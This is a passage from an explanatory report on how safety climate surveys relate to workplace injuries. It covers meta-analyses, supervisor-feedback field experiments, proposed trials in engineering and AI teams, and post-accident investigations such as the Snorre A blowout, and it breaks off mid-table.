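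A common threshold for averaging is 0.70. In the factories Zohar and Luria studied, the median for work groups was 0.80, but the values ranged from 0.60 to 0.98, so some groups were below the threshold.

The index depends heavily on the variance expected from random answers. Zohar and Luria point out that people tend to use only part of a scale. If politeness keeps a company's respondents from answering below 3, random answers would vary only between 3 and 5, and σ² would be about 0.67. The first team's r_wg would then drop from 0.75 to 0.25 for the same answers. Partly for this reason, they measured climate strength by the standard deviation instead.

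Team averages can be used to assess particular supervisors only if teams also differ from one another. In Zohar and Luria's data, about 17 per cent of the variation in workers' answers about supervisors was between groups. The rest was between people in the same group, and some of it probably reflects temperament. In their chapter on smaller firms, Payne and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, in which agreeable people rated safety climate slightly better (a correlation of 0.18) and neurotic people slightly worse (−0.18). Averaging a team's answers evens out some of these differences.

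### Zohar's first study and a larger successor

Zohar's 1980 study used 40 statements in a stratified sample of 20 Israeli industrial organisations. The statements covered eight themes:

- the importance of safety training
- management's attitudes to safety
- the effect of safe conduct on promotion
- the effect of safe conduct on social status
- the level of risk at the workplace
- the effect of the required work pace on safety
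- the status of the safety officer
- the status of the safety committee

Employees of the same company largely agreed with one another. Companies with better climates tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. Workers' perceptions of management's attitudes were one of the two themes that did most to determine the overall level of climate.

The inspectors' judgements were a useful check on the questionnaire because they came from outside the workforce. But 20 organisations is a small sample, and the inspectors judged safety programmes rather than counting accidents. Workers and inspectors may also have been responding to the same visible artefacts, such as a busy safety committee. Their agreement is good evidence that the questionnaire measured something real about the workplace, but not that it measured underlying assumptions.

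Zohar and Luria's later study was much larger, with 3,952 workers in 401 groups at 36 factories. After the survey, observers visited each group seven times at random moments over three months and recorded the share of observed behaviour that was safe. A senior inspector separately audited each factory for hazards such as noise, fire and toxic substances. Factory-level climate correlated at 0.46 with the audit scores, and group-level climate correlated at 0.38 with safe behaviour.

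Observers rated 66 per cent of behaviour as safe on average. The second figure means that a group whose climate was one standard deviation better, or about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, would be expected to reach about 71 per cent. That gain is modest, but it could prevent many injuries in a factory where people handle machines all day.

Top management seems to influence workers mainly through their supervisors. Workers' views of top management predicted their behaviour only weakly, and the climate in their own group statistically accounted for all of that effect. Zohar and Luria attribute this to supervisors being able to praise or criticise somebody the same day, while a promotion or pay rise from higher up is distant and uncertain.

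### What the meta-analyses found

Researchers have since pooled dozens of studies. The psychologist Sharon Clarke found in 2006 that climate was related to safe behaviour, especially voluntary behaviour, but only weakly to accidents. She published a separate meta-analysis that year, which covered 19 studies according to Kines and colleagues. In it, perceptions of safety predicted accidents better than attitudes to safety did. This supports asking people what their managers do rather than what they themselves believe about safety.

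Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined 90 studies of the personal and organisational factors behind safe behaviour, accidents and injuries. They separated individuals' perceptions of safety climate from group averages, and included an average only where members agreed closely enough or the original data described the whole group. Group climate was more strongly related to accidents and injuries than any other overall factor they examined, including personality traits and general leadership. *Safety Climate and Injuries*, by Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), also distinguished injuries that happened before the survey from those that happened after it.

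| Meta-analysis | Climate measured for | Injuries counted | Samples | Correlation with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals | Before or after the survey | 27 | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups | Before or after the survey | 13 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals | Before the survey | 32 | −0.16 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | Before the survey | 10 | −0.29 |
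| Beus and colleagues | Groups | After the survey | 11 | −0.24 |

The minus signs mean that better climates go with fewer injuries. Both teams adjusted their correlations to allow for imperfect measurement, which made them stronger. Without the adjustment, Christian and colleagues' group figure would be −0.34.

Averaging answers over a group removes much of the personal variation, which helps explain why the group correlations are larger. Because these correlations describe groups, they do not show that an individual worker with a favourable view of management is less likely to get hurt.

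Christian and colleagues searched only for published, peer-reviewed articles, while Beus and colleagues also looked for unpublished work. Journals may be more likely to publish striking results, so this difference could account for part of the gap between −0.39 and the two smaller group figures, although the teams' methods also differed in other ways.

A more recent meta-analysis, *How Is Safety Climate Formed?* (He et al., 2019), compares the factors that produce a safety climate, including features of the job and the organisation, relations with leaders, and workers' personalities. It does not update the estimates for injuries.

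### What a correlation of this size means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For −0.24 this is about 6 per cent, and for −0.39 about 15 per cent. These small shares understate how useful a survey can be for deciding where to look first.

Suppose a company ranks its 200 work groups by climate score. If the correlation with injuries is −0.24, about 42 of the 100 groups with better scores will be in the half with more injuries, compared with about 58 of the other 100. At −0.39 the numbers would be 37 and 63. (These figures assume bell-shaped distributions, which injury counts only roughly follow.) A safety manager who has time to visit 20 groups would do better to choose those with the lowest scores than to choose at random. But a good score would not show that a particular group is safe, because more than a third of the groups with good scores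 would still have above-average injuries.

Results also vary widely between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the underlying correlation between group climate and later injuries ranges from about −0.65 to 0.18 across settings, so in some workplaces a better climate may not be associated with fewer injuries.

In the studies that Beus and colleagues pooled, climate also predicted injuries less well the longer the period over which researchers counted them. A survey from two years ago may describe a supervisor who has since left. But injuries are rare enough that researchers often need a long period to record enough of them.

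### Whether injuries shape climate

Many researchers compared questionnaire answers with injuries from the previous year. A negative correlation in such a study is weak evidence that climate affects injuries, because the injuries came first. If a worker loses a finger in March, colleagues who fill in a survey in June will probably rate their managers lower. The lower ratings may be accurate, since an injury can reveal that management had neglected a hazard.

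Beus and colleagues therefore treated these studies as tests of how injuries affect climate. For groups, the correlation between injuries and later climate (−0.29) was slightly stronger than that between climate and later injuries (−0.24), and they concluded that injuries predict climate better than the reverse. But the difference is small, and the confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty around each estimate, overlap widely. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis had found the opposite pattern, with −0.22 for earlier injuries and −0.33 for later ones, although it mixed individual and group climates. Together, the two results suggest that injuries and climate affect each other, but they do not establish which effect is stronger.

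Some questionnaires make this problem worse by including statements about how dangerous the job is. Beus and colleagues regarded such items as contamination, because a job like firefighting is dangerous even under good managers. They expected contaminated questionnaires to show weaker links with injuries, but the links with past injuries were stronger. This is probably because people who have recently seen a colleague hurt rate the job as dangerous, in which case the questionnaire partly measures the injuries themselves.

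Even when a survey measures climate before injuries occur, a third factor may explain both. For example, a machine without guards might lead workers to think badly of management in January and injure one of them in July. The survey results would predict the injury, but improving workers' perceptions without fitting a guard would not have prevented it. To test whether improving the climate reduces injuries, researchers need to change how some managers act and compare the results with those of managers who carry on as before.

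### When the same people report climate and outcomes

A worker who dislikes the company may rate managers poorly and also remember more accidents, while one who wants to make a good impression may praise the managers and claim to follow every rule. Either bias can create a correlation between answers even if climate has no effect on behaviour.

Correlations can be very high when all the data come from one questionnaire. *The development and validation of the Chinese safety climate scale*, with a sample of 1,570, reports a correlation of 0.77 between safety climate and respondents' self-reported tendency to behave safely. This is twice the 0.38 that Zohar and Luria obtained with trained observers. The studies differed in other ways, so self-report may not explain the whole gap, but the two correlations do not measure the same thing.

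Studies that used injury records provide the best evidence that same-source bias can't easily explain the link between safety climate and injuries. If self-report were creating the link, it should be weaker when the injury data come from medical or official files. Christian and colleagues found that it wasn't. At group level, the correlation was −0.42 for recorded injuries and −0.21 for self-reported ones, though only two studies supplied the second figure. At individual level, it was −0.20 for recorded injuries and −0.13 for self-reported ones. The evidence is weaker for behaviour, because nearly all the individual-level studies relied on people's descriptions of their own conduct.

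Researchers still often rely on self-report, because it is cheap and many workplaces keep poor records. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries* reports interviews conducted in 2023 with 1,203 workers at 22 large building sites in Ethiopia. More than a third had been injured in the previous twelve months. Workers who reported a poor safety climate had 1.53 times the odds of injury of those who reported a good one. If 30 per cent of workers in good climates were injured, about 40 per cent would be injured in poor ones. The difference is large enough to matter, but the same workers reported both the climate and the injuries, and they rated the climate after the injuries had happened, so being injured may have lowered their ratings.

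### Missing injuries and missing answers

Injury records are also seriously flawed. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or losing a bonus. Payne and colleagues add that under-reporting is worse where the safety climate is poor.

Under-reporting can hide a real difference in injuries. For example, a site with a good climate might have 20 injuries a year and record 16, while a site with a poor climate has 40 and also records 16. A researcher who relied on the records would find no difference, although the second site has twice as many injuries. Hospitals face a similar difficulty. *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units* (Teuma Custo, Teuma Custo and Buttigieg, 2019) discusses earlier research in which clearer safety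 information went with more recorded treatment errors, possibly because staff disclosed errors they would otherwise have covered up.

Some researchers infer that the true relation between climate and injuries must be stronger than the published one, which is plausible but not certain. At a site where people fear their managers, workers may hide injuries and also give flattering answers to the survey. The site would appear to have both a good climate and few injuries, which would exaggerate the correlation.

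People who don't answer can also distort a survey. Suppose 60 of 100 employees respond and give an average score of 4.0, while the other 40 would have given 3.0. The true average is 3.6, and the missing people include many of those with the most to complain about. A survey conducted in the workplace, for example, is likely to miss employees who are at home with an injury.

Zohar and Luria had workers answer anonymously during paid hours and collected the forms themselves. Workers could decline by staying away from the session, and management couldn't find out who had done so. Eighty-eight per cent took part, which makes bias from missing workers less likely within the factories, but the factories had volunteered, so a company with something to hide could have refused.

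Anonymity is hard to guarantee in small teams, because researchers must know which team each form came from. If the average in a team of five falls from 4.4 to 3.6, one person may have changed an answer from 5 to 1, and the supervisor may be able to guess who. Organisations can withhold results for groups below a minimum size, but then they have no results for small teams, some of which may do the most hazardous work.

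### Climate and speaking up

A good climate might prevent accidents partly by encouraging people to voice concerns. Christian and colleagues counted this as part of safety participation, which is voluntary safe behaviour. For individuals, climate correlated at 0.59 with participation and 0.48 with following mandatory rules, but these estimates were uncertain enough that the difference may be due to chance.

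Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice*, surveyed 249 employees of three Chinese companies, mainly in manufacturing and construction, about speaking up on safety. Employees rated management's attitude to safety and also rated statements about themselves, such as "I make suggestions about how safety can be improved". The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.52.

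The researchers also measured psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak frankly without harming one's career or standing. When they took it into account, the estimated effect of climate on speaking up fell by about a fifth. This fits the idea that a good climate leads people to speak up more by making them feel safer, but psychological safety did not explain most of the association.

The researchers acknowledge that all the answers came from the same people at one time, and that the influence may run the other way, since employees who often raise concerns may help to create a good climate. They did not count how often employees objected or record what managers did next. More than half of the employees had under three years of work experience, so many may never have had to contradict a senior colleague over something expensive.

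A stronger test at the infusion-pump company would compare each team's climate score with the objections its engineers raised at later release meetings. But a team might raise few objections because its engineers were afraid to speak up or because they had found few faults. Researchers could address this by looking only at faults that later came to light and asking whether anyone had known about them and kept quiet.

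### Rare accidents

The meta-analyses mostly cover occupational injuries, from slips and minor cuts to serious harm. These injuries are a poor guide to the risk of explosions, crashes or other failures of a whole system, as BP found at Texas City. Asking about system safety, as BST did at NASA, makes staff think of the right hazard, but it doesn't give researchers more accidents to compare the answers with.

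A calculation with invented rates shows how severe this shortage is. Suppose that plants with good climates have a major accident once in 1,000 years of operation, and plants with poor climates once in 500 years. If researchers surveyed 400 plants, half of each kind, and followed them for five years, they should expect about one accident in the first group and two in the second, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubled risk, they would need roughly 70 accidents, which would take more than a century with 400 plants.

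Researchers can get more data by counting smaller failures of the same technology. Payne and colleagues examined whether process safety climate in chemical plants predicts later process incidents and reflects earlier ones. Teuma Custo and colleagues surveyed 215 staff in three intensive care units in Malta and found fewer clinical incidents where staff thought the safety procedures suited their work (a correlation of −0.27) and the safety information was clear (−0.30). These incidents bear more directly on system safety than a worker's cut hand does. But a climate that prevents small leaks or wrong doses will prevent disasters only if they share causes with those smaller failures, which investigators have to establish separately for each kind of hazard.

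## Field experiments with managers and supervisors

Surveys can't settle whether a better safety climate prevents injuries, so researchers have also run experiments. The best-known ones made a small, inexpensive change to how supervisors talk about safety in everyday conversation with their workers.

### Counting conversations about safety

*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes a field experiment in a metal-processing plant. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about recent exchanges with their supervisor, and each week told the supervisor how often safety had come up. Section managers, the supervisors' bosses, saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety had high priority. They also learned to do the interviews so that some feedback could continue after the researchers left.

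Supervisors of 18 work groups received feedback, and another 18 groups served as a comparison. Among the supervisors who received feedback, the share of exchanges that concerned safety rose from 9 to 58 per cent. Their groups had fewer minor injuries and better climate scores, while the comparison groups did not change. Earplug use also changed significantly. Workers may have reported fewer injuries because their supervisor had started asking about safety, but the change in earplug use suggests that their behaviour changed as well.

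Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, extended the method to 49 supervisors and 556 workers across an oil refinery, a plant making pasta and baked goods, and a dairy. Supervisors received feedback every two weeks for three months, and the researchers kept observing for four months afterwards. Workers filled in a short form about the previous two hours, ticking the topics of any conversation with their supervisor and quoting one sentence from it. The researchers checked the quotation against the ticked topics. Senior managers received summaries that included productivity figures, to show them that the extra attention to safety had not reduced output.

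In the refining section of the oil plant, safety came up in about 35 per cent of exchanges at first, 50 per cent by the end of the feedback and 70 per cent four months later. Unsafe acts, such as using tools that could strike a spark, fell from about 20 per cent of observations to almost none. The baked-goods plant started from a better position because a multinational known for its emphasis on safety had recently bought a majority stake. Unsafe acts there fell from 16 per cent to nearly zero. At the dairy, about 30 per cent of observed behaviour was still unsafe at the end.

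The dairy workers were especially reluctant to keep doors shut. Many times a day, a worker pushing a cart had to stop, open the door, go through, stop again and close it, so people jammed the doors open. Zohar and Luria attributed the smaller improvement to the time and effort this rule required. If they are right, attention from supervisors may be less effective at getting workers to follow a rule when the rule is more inconvenient.

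None of the three plants had a comparison group, so something else may have caused the improvements. The researchers pointed to correlations between −0.57 and −0.91 over time between supervisors' talk about safety and workers' unsafe acts, but two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions for nine months will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The researchers measured climate only at the refinery, where it improved significantly between surveys one month before the feedback and two months after it.

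Pete Kines, who also led the work on the Nordic questionnaire, tested the method on Danish building sites with colleagues including Zohar, and the team published the trial in 2010. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes it in *Improving construction site safety through safety communication of foremen*. Over 16 weeks, the researchers gave four foremen eight coaching sessions on bringing safety into daily conversation. Three other foremen knew only that researchers were recording what they and their workers talked about. The researchers followed up 8 and 16 weeks after the coaching. In all, they conducted 1,693 interviews and made 22,077 observations of whether ladders, guard rails and behaviour met the safety requirements.

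In the two groups of coached foremen and their workers, safety talk became 4.6 times as frequent overall, and the share of correct observations rose by 7 per cent in one group and 12 per cent in the other. The three comparison groups showed no significant trend. Safety climate hardly changed, however: only one coached group improved, and only on one of the questionnaire's seven dimensions. With two groups and seven dimensions, chance alone would produce at least one such improvement about half the time at the usual 5 per cent threshold, if the dimensions were independent (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51). The team collected only 105 questionnaires, so it may also have missed a real change.

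The sites therefore became safer without a clear improvement in climate. Railings, coverings and access ways improved most, and a foreman can have those fixed without changing anyone's view of the company's priorities. A trial with seven foremen can't establish EU-OSHA's conclusion that better communication between management and workers "will always improve safety at any given workplace".

### One trial as a causal chain

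The theory behind these trials is that feedback leads a supervisor to talk differently, which changes workers' view of what the supervisor will reward, and workers then change how they work. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, gathered data at every step.

They worked with a company that builds steel and aluminium sections for large metal structures. Its manufacturing division had 364 workers in 26 teams. A random number generator picked 13 supervisors to receive feedback, and the other 13 received none until the project ended. One of the chosen supervisors was about to retire and refused, so the researchers moved him to the comparison group and drew a replacement at random.

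Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random moments in the working day and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor in their last conversation. Each supervisor in the feedback group then spent 30 to 45 minutes with a graduate student, who had about an hour's training for the task. They looked at a chart of the team's answers, and the supervisor chose a target for the next round. The researchers did this twice, six weeks apart. Workers filled in questionnaires six to eight weeks before the 12-week programme and again six to eight weeks after it.

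| Measure | Source | Teams with feedback | Other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in the last conversation (1–3) | Workers, by phone | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in the last conversation (1–3) | Workers, by phone | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | Workers, by questionnaire | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workload (1–5) | Workers, by questionnaire | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
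| Own safe behaviour (1–5) | Workers, by questionnaire | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Protection against hazards (1–10) | Outside safety consultants | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The students finished the second round of phone calls before the second feedback session, so the change in how supervisors talked followed a single feedback session with each of them. Nobody recorded what supervisors said, and the figures describe what workers heard. Zohar and Polachek preferred this measure because workers can act only on what they take a supervisor to mean. The published results for teamwork contain an error, since they give an initial average of 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1.

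*From talk to perceived priorities.* Climate scores rose by 0.61 points in the teams with feedback and by 0.10 in the others. The difference of 0.51 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a programme that took less than two hours of each supervisor's time. This step is not fully independent of the previous one, because one of the statements in the phone interview, that the supervisor "made me feel that he cares about my safety", could easily have come from a climate questionnaire.

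Workers in the feedback group reported safer behaviour, but so did workers in the comparison group, perhaps because the phone calls reminded everyone about safety. The consultants' audits are better evidence, because the consultants did not know which supervisors had received feedback and scored only hazards that the team itself could control, such as those from hand-held equipment. Audit scores rose by 1.78 points in the feedback group and fell slightly in the comparison group.

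Random assignment makes it likely that the feedback caused these improvements, but it doesn't show that they happened in the order the theory predicts. Supervisors may have had the hazards removed first, leading workers to conclude that safety mattered. Workers rated climate and their own behaviour in the same questionnaire, so their answers can't show which changed first. Zohar and Polachek also did not test whether climate improved most in the teams whose supervisors had changed most, and they did not count injuries.

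### How quickly climate can move

These trials are good evidence that leaders can improve a climate within months. In Zohar and Polachek's trial, workers noticed different priorities in conversation within about six weeks, and climate scores were higher five months after the programme began. Teams whose supervisors received feedback worked in the same plant, under the same manufacturing manager, as teams whose supervisors did not, so a rush of orders or a serious accident would have affected both groups. Supervisors without feedback could also talk to those who received it and may have copied them, in which case the trial understated the effect.

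The feedback raised climate scores but did not clearly increase the strength of the climate, meaning agreement within teams. Zohar and Polachek reported that the share of variation in scores that lay between teams rose from 14 to 20 per cent, and took this as a sign of greater agreement within each team. But an improvement in half the teams would widen the gaps between teams even if agreement within them stayed the same. The standard deviation of individual scores in the feedback group barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69.

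All four trials share an author, Zohar, who also developed the theory they test, so independent work is valuable. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, ran a field experiment in health care with activities at several levels of the organisation and found significant improvements in safety climate and behaviour. They chose this approach partly because earlier trials had concentrated on supervisors.

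Zohar and Polachek wrote that they had searched the main databases and found no peer-reviewed trial aimed at improving any organisational climate, although Zohar had already published two such trials. Reviewers have since found more. *A systematic review of the safety climate intervention literature* (2019) covers 19 studies, of which 17 reported a significant improvement in climate. Ten of the 19 only compared results before and after the intervention, while eight also compared groups. If each study had a 70 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement, only about 13 would be expected to report one, so researchers may have left some failures unpublished.

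Evidence on accidents is less encouraging. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed many kinds of programme and found that those aimed at safety climate had modest effects over short follow-up periods. The Campbell Collaboration, which published the review, states that the search for studies ended in July 2015, so the evidence is older than the publication date suggests.

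More recent reviews have not filled the gap. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), which covers 53 earlier reviews, reports that only three of 90 evaluations of safety training measured accidents or injuries. *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers’ Safety, Work Environment* found three studies of climate programmes and judged the evidence insufficient to guide practice.

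Training also tends to improve immediate outcomes, such as knowledge, more than behaviour. In *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 100 samples, training raised safety knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations but voluntary safe behaviour by only 0.25. A company that evaluates a programme by what staff know or say afterwards will probably overestimate how much their work has changed.

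Researchers have run fewer experiments with senior managers than with supervisors. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) assesses 80 studies of senior managers. Site visits, clear safety objectives and open reporting were associated with better results, but most of the studies were correlational and few tried to establish cause. The link with site visits, for example, may exist because successful firms have more time for them.

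### Why the trials say little about culture

The four trials were too short to show a change in culture, as the longest follow-up was about four months. Zohar and Polachek planned to measure again after a year but had to cancel when the company changed owners. They mention casual conversations suggesting that the effect lasted for at least some participants, which is weak evidence. A supervisor can form a habit in four months, but that is too short to tell whether the habit would continue after that supervisor left.

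The researchers also didn't measure assumptions. A supervisor who begins to mention safety in most conversations may have come to believe that accidents are preventable, or may just think that their manager is counting those conversations. At the refinery and the dairy, safety talk kept increasing after the feedback stopped, which suggests that supervisors weren't only reacting to the researchers. But managers there had announced from the start that the new practice would become normal, so supervisors may have expected somebody to keep checking.

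The researchers also did not investigate why supervisors in the metal-processing plant had raised safety in only 9 per cent of exchanges. The supervisors may have thought that experienced workers would find reminders insulting, or that safety was the safety officer's job. Feedback may work in either case. But if people assume safety is the safety officer's job, that assumption could also affect how the plant buys machines and hires contractors, and better conversations on the shop floor would not change those decisions.

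This gap matters to regulators, who must decide whether a company's plan to correct a weak culture is likely to work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must do this when an assessment finds weaknesses at a nuclear plant. Branch and Olson (2011) searched research on safety culture and related subjects, such as organisational change and public health, for their report to the commission, *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*.

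They found plenty of advice but little proof. No single approach had clear support, and they wrote that there was "no simple recipe" for designing a programme or judging whether it would work. They reported that deliberate attempts to change established organisations are difficult and frequently fail, and their summary identifies no programme that had reliably changed a safety culture. The general advice on managing change, such as creating urgency and communicating a vision, seemed sensible to them, but the high failure rate suggested that managers struggle to follow it.

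Branch and Olson, like Schein, held that neither observed behaviour nor people's own reports reliably reveal assumptions. They recommended that organisations first find out why things are as they are, then write down how each planned activity should lead to the next result, and later check that the correction has lasted without harmful side effects. Zohar and Polachek did the second step well in their trial, spelling out their chain of causes and collecting data along it, but the trial lacks the initial diagnosis and the later check.

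The kind of work matters too. In these plants a supervisor could see within seconds whether somebody was wearing earplugs, and praise or correct them on the spot. Workers did similar tasks every day, so they had many chances to learn what the supervisor would reward. The refinery study came closest to addressing system safety, because a spark there could have started a fire that spread to a nearby oil storage farm and chemical plants. Even there, the researchers observed individual precautions, not the decisions about design, maintenance or staffing that often contribute to major accidents.

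### What a trial among engineers would need

Engineers and AI researchers may not learn about their mistakes for months. At the infusion-pump company, a software flaw could stay hidden until a hospital loses power. An AI researcher might test a model on questions from its training data, which makes the model look more capable or safer than it is, and nobody may notice until after release. A trial in either workplace would have to differ in several ways from the ones in factories.

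Feedback would have to focus more on decisions than on conversation. In a laboratory where people discuss safety all day, researchers would learn little about priorities by counting how often it is mentioned. They could instead ask staff what happened the last time somebody brought the manager bad news, including whether the manager asked for more tests, changed the schedule or asked for proof of harm. The manager would then see the team's answers, as the supervisors did in Zohar and Polachek's trial. The doors at the dairy are a reason for caution, because delaying a release is a much bigger sacrifice than closing a door.

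Important decisions are also rare. Suppose a company has 26 managers, as many as there were supervisors in that trial, and coaches half of them. Each manager decides twice a year whether to delay a release because of a serious objection. Coached managers delay in 50 per cent of these cases and the others in 30 per cent. After six months, each group would have made 13 decisions, with six or seven delays expected in the coached group and about four in the other. A difference that small could easily arise by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the two rates, the company would need about 93 decisions in each group, which would take about three and a half years. It would probably take longer, because decisions by the same manager tend to be alike.

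Researchers could shorten the wait by planting known faults in draft designs or test results. They could then record whether anyone noticed, whether that person told the manager, and what the manager did. They would have to remove every planted fault before release. Staff might also resent the deception, or hunt for planted faults and neglect real ones.

Separating the groups would be harder than in a factory. Two teams that work on the same AI model may share code, data and a release date, so a coached manager who delays the release also delays it for the comparison team. The company could treat everyone working on one model as a single group, but might then have only three or four groups. One way to make better use of a few groups is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually receives the programme, in random order. *Effectiveness- and cost effectiveness of a structured method*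 (Lohela-Karlsson, Ersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for such a trial of a combined system for managing staff and patient safety in Swedish health care.

The programme would also have to include the executives who set release dates, because a team leader can praise an engineer for raising an objection but may have no power to postpone the launch. If executives overrule the leader, the coaching could damage the climate, since staff would see an objection welcomed and then ignored.

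To learn about culture, researchers would also have to test predictions about each team's assumptions, as Guldenmund proposed, and continue the study until some of the coached managers had left. They could then compare the decisions of successors who had not been coached.

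## Workplaces examined by both survey and closer investigation

Researchers have to identify a team's assumptions before they can test predictions about them. A questionnaire is poorly suited to this because its author must already know which beliefs to ask about. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that people's stated values don't explain.

A few workplaces have had both a survey and a closer investigation, sometimes because of a serious accident. These cases provide a way to check what surveys reveal about culture.

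### How researchers look for unstated assumptions

Schein favoured group interviews, in which an outsider asks members of an organisation to list its artefacts, such as how meetings run and what gets people promoted, and then its espoused values. The outsider then keeps asking about the artefacts that those values don't explain.

At the infusion-pump company, a puzzling artefact might be the agenda for release meetings. It always includes a slot for objections, and engineers complain about releases over lunch, but the minutes of the last 14 meetings record no objections. Everyone in the group says objections are welcome. When the outsider asks why nobody raises any, an engineer explains that a competent team sorts out its problems beforehand. The others nod, except for a newcomer, who looks surprised. The group seems to assume that objecting in the meeting means admitting failure. If so,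 an engineer who finds a fault on the morning of a meeting will probably try to get it postponed, or keep quiet.

Researchers can also sit in on meetings and watch what happens when somebody brings bad news. The chair may ask for details, demand proof or move on to the next item. A single response means little, but if the chair has moved on eight times out of ten, the researcher can ask about the pattern.

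Researchers can trace past decisions through minutes, emails and test reports. It helps to choose the decisions by a rule, such as every release in the past two years that was more than a week late, because people mostly remember the ones that ended badly. Dated documents show what people knew at the time, but leave out anything they thought unwise to write down.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) recommends comparing what a company says with what it does. A survey of crews at the drilling company Transocean indicated that they thought its planning process, THINK, was sound, but the Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the company had not properly put its planning and risk management into practice at the Macondo well. A gap like this suggests that an unstated belief is influencing how people work,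 but it does not show which belief. The crews may have seen the forms as something for auditors, or the instructions may have been too vague to follow.

All these methods depend on the observer's judgement. Someone from aviation, where pilots read checklists aloud, may mistake a quiet drilling crew for a careless one. Two observers with different backgrounds can reduce this risk by writing down their interpretations separately before comparing them.

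Managers can also limit what a researcher sees, because they usually decide which meetings the researcher may attend. People may be more polite to a colleague with bad news when a stranger is taking notes. The company often pays for the work, which gives a consultant who hopes to be hired again a reason to soften criticism.

Samples are also small. Suppose that, of the pump company's 300 staff, only the 15 who maintain its test equipment hold the dangerous assumption. A random group of 12 staff would include none of them more than half the time (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54). Even if one of them attended, that person might not want to contradict 11 colleagues.

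### A survey before the Snorre blowout

Snorre Alpha, or Snorre A, is an oil and gas platform off Norway. Its staff took part in a safety culture survey in 2003. In 2004 the crew lost control of a well, and gas escaped through the seabed and surrounded the platform. The gas did not ignite, and nobody died.

The Norwegian safety researcher Stian Antonsen compared the survey results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout, one by the petroleum safety regulator. The survey had suggested a much healthier organisation than the one the investigators described. If such surveys have predictive value, this one should have given some sign of the problems that the investigators found a year later.

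Whether the survey missed the problem depends on what the problem was. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) used the investigations to reconstruct what happened. Statoil, the platform's operator, was clearing an old well to drill a new one from the same place. The old well's steel casing had holes, which an earlier operator had covered with an inner pipe. A plug further down held back high-pressure gas.

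On 2 November, planners agreed to pierce the plug before pulling out the inner pipe, because the pipe would help guide the piercing tool. They did not work out that pulling the pipe afterwards would expose the damaged casing to the pressure of the reservoir. They also postponed a risk meeting until 19 November, but the rig finished its previous job two days early, work on the well began on the 19th, and the planners cancelled the meeting.

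The leaders of the unit that ran Snorre A had made "delivery on production" the goal that set standards for everyone's work. According to Wackers and Coeckelbergh, employees' critical remarks about control of the well were suppressed. Climate questionnaires are supposed to detect such problems, so the survey either missed them or came too early. Statoil became the platform's operator in 2003, making it the staff's third employer in four years, and then negotiated a change of drilling contractor while planning the work on the well. The survey may have been accurate when people answered it but out of date by November 2004.

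Statoil planned the job on land with little involvement from the drilling staff offshore, even though some of them had worked on the same well in 1995 and knew about a hole in the casing. Even honest survey answers from the platform's staff could reveal little about the assumptions of the planners on land.

The well's files had moved offices twice as the platform changed hands, and some may have been lost. Staff can't report on documents they don't know exist, so an audit would have been a better way to find this problem than a survey.

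Favourable answers may also have reflected real strengths. As the gas spread, the platform manager reduced the number of people on board to 75 and then 35. Those who stayed restored main power and pumped heavy drilling mud into the well until it stopped flowing. Wackers and Coeckelbergh attribute the crew's success partly to trust in one another's skills, regular emergency exercises and long familiarity with the platform. A survey could correctly record a crew's trust and competence without revealing that planners on land would skip a risk assessment.

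The investigations did not prevent further trouble at Statoil. After a well incident on another platform, Gullfaks C, in May 2010, the regulator ordered the company to commission follow-up studies. IRIS (2011), a Norwegian research institute, was asked to explain, among other things, why the measures taken after the Snorre blowout had not had the desired effect on Gullfaks C.

### Two kinds of answer at Norway's rail administration

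The Snorre survey and investigations took place a year apart and covered partly different groups of people. The Norwegian National Rail Administration, which managed the country's railway infrastructure, used questionnaires and interviews in the same assessment. In 2009 the rail safety regulator had authorised it to operate for three years on condition that it improved its safety management, including its culture. The administration hired DNV, a Norwegian risk-management firm.

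*Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) describes DNV's first assessment, in 2010, and a follow-up in 2011. Managers and employees filled in separate questionnaires, with a response rate of 74 per cent in 2010 and nearly 80 per cent in 2011. Across the two assessments, DNV also conducted more than 200 interviews, each about 70 minutes long, with people at every level.

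| Subject | Questionnaires | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
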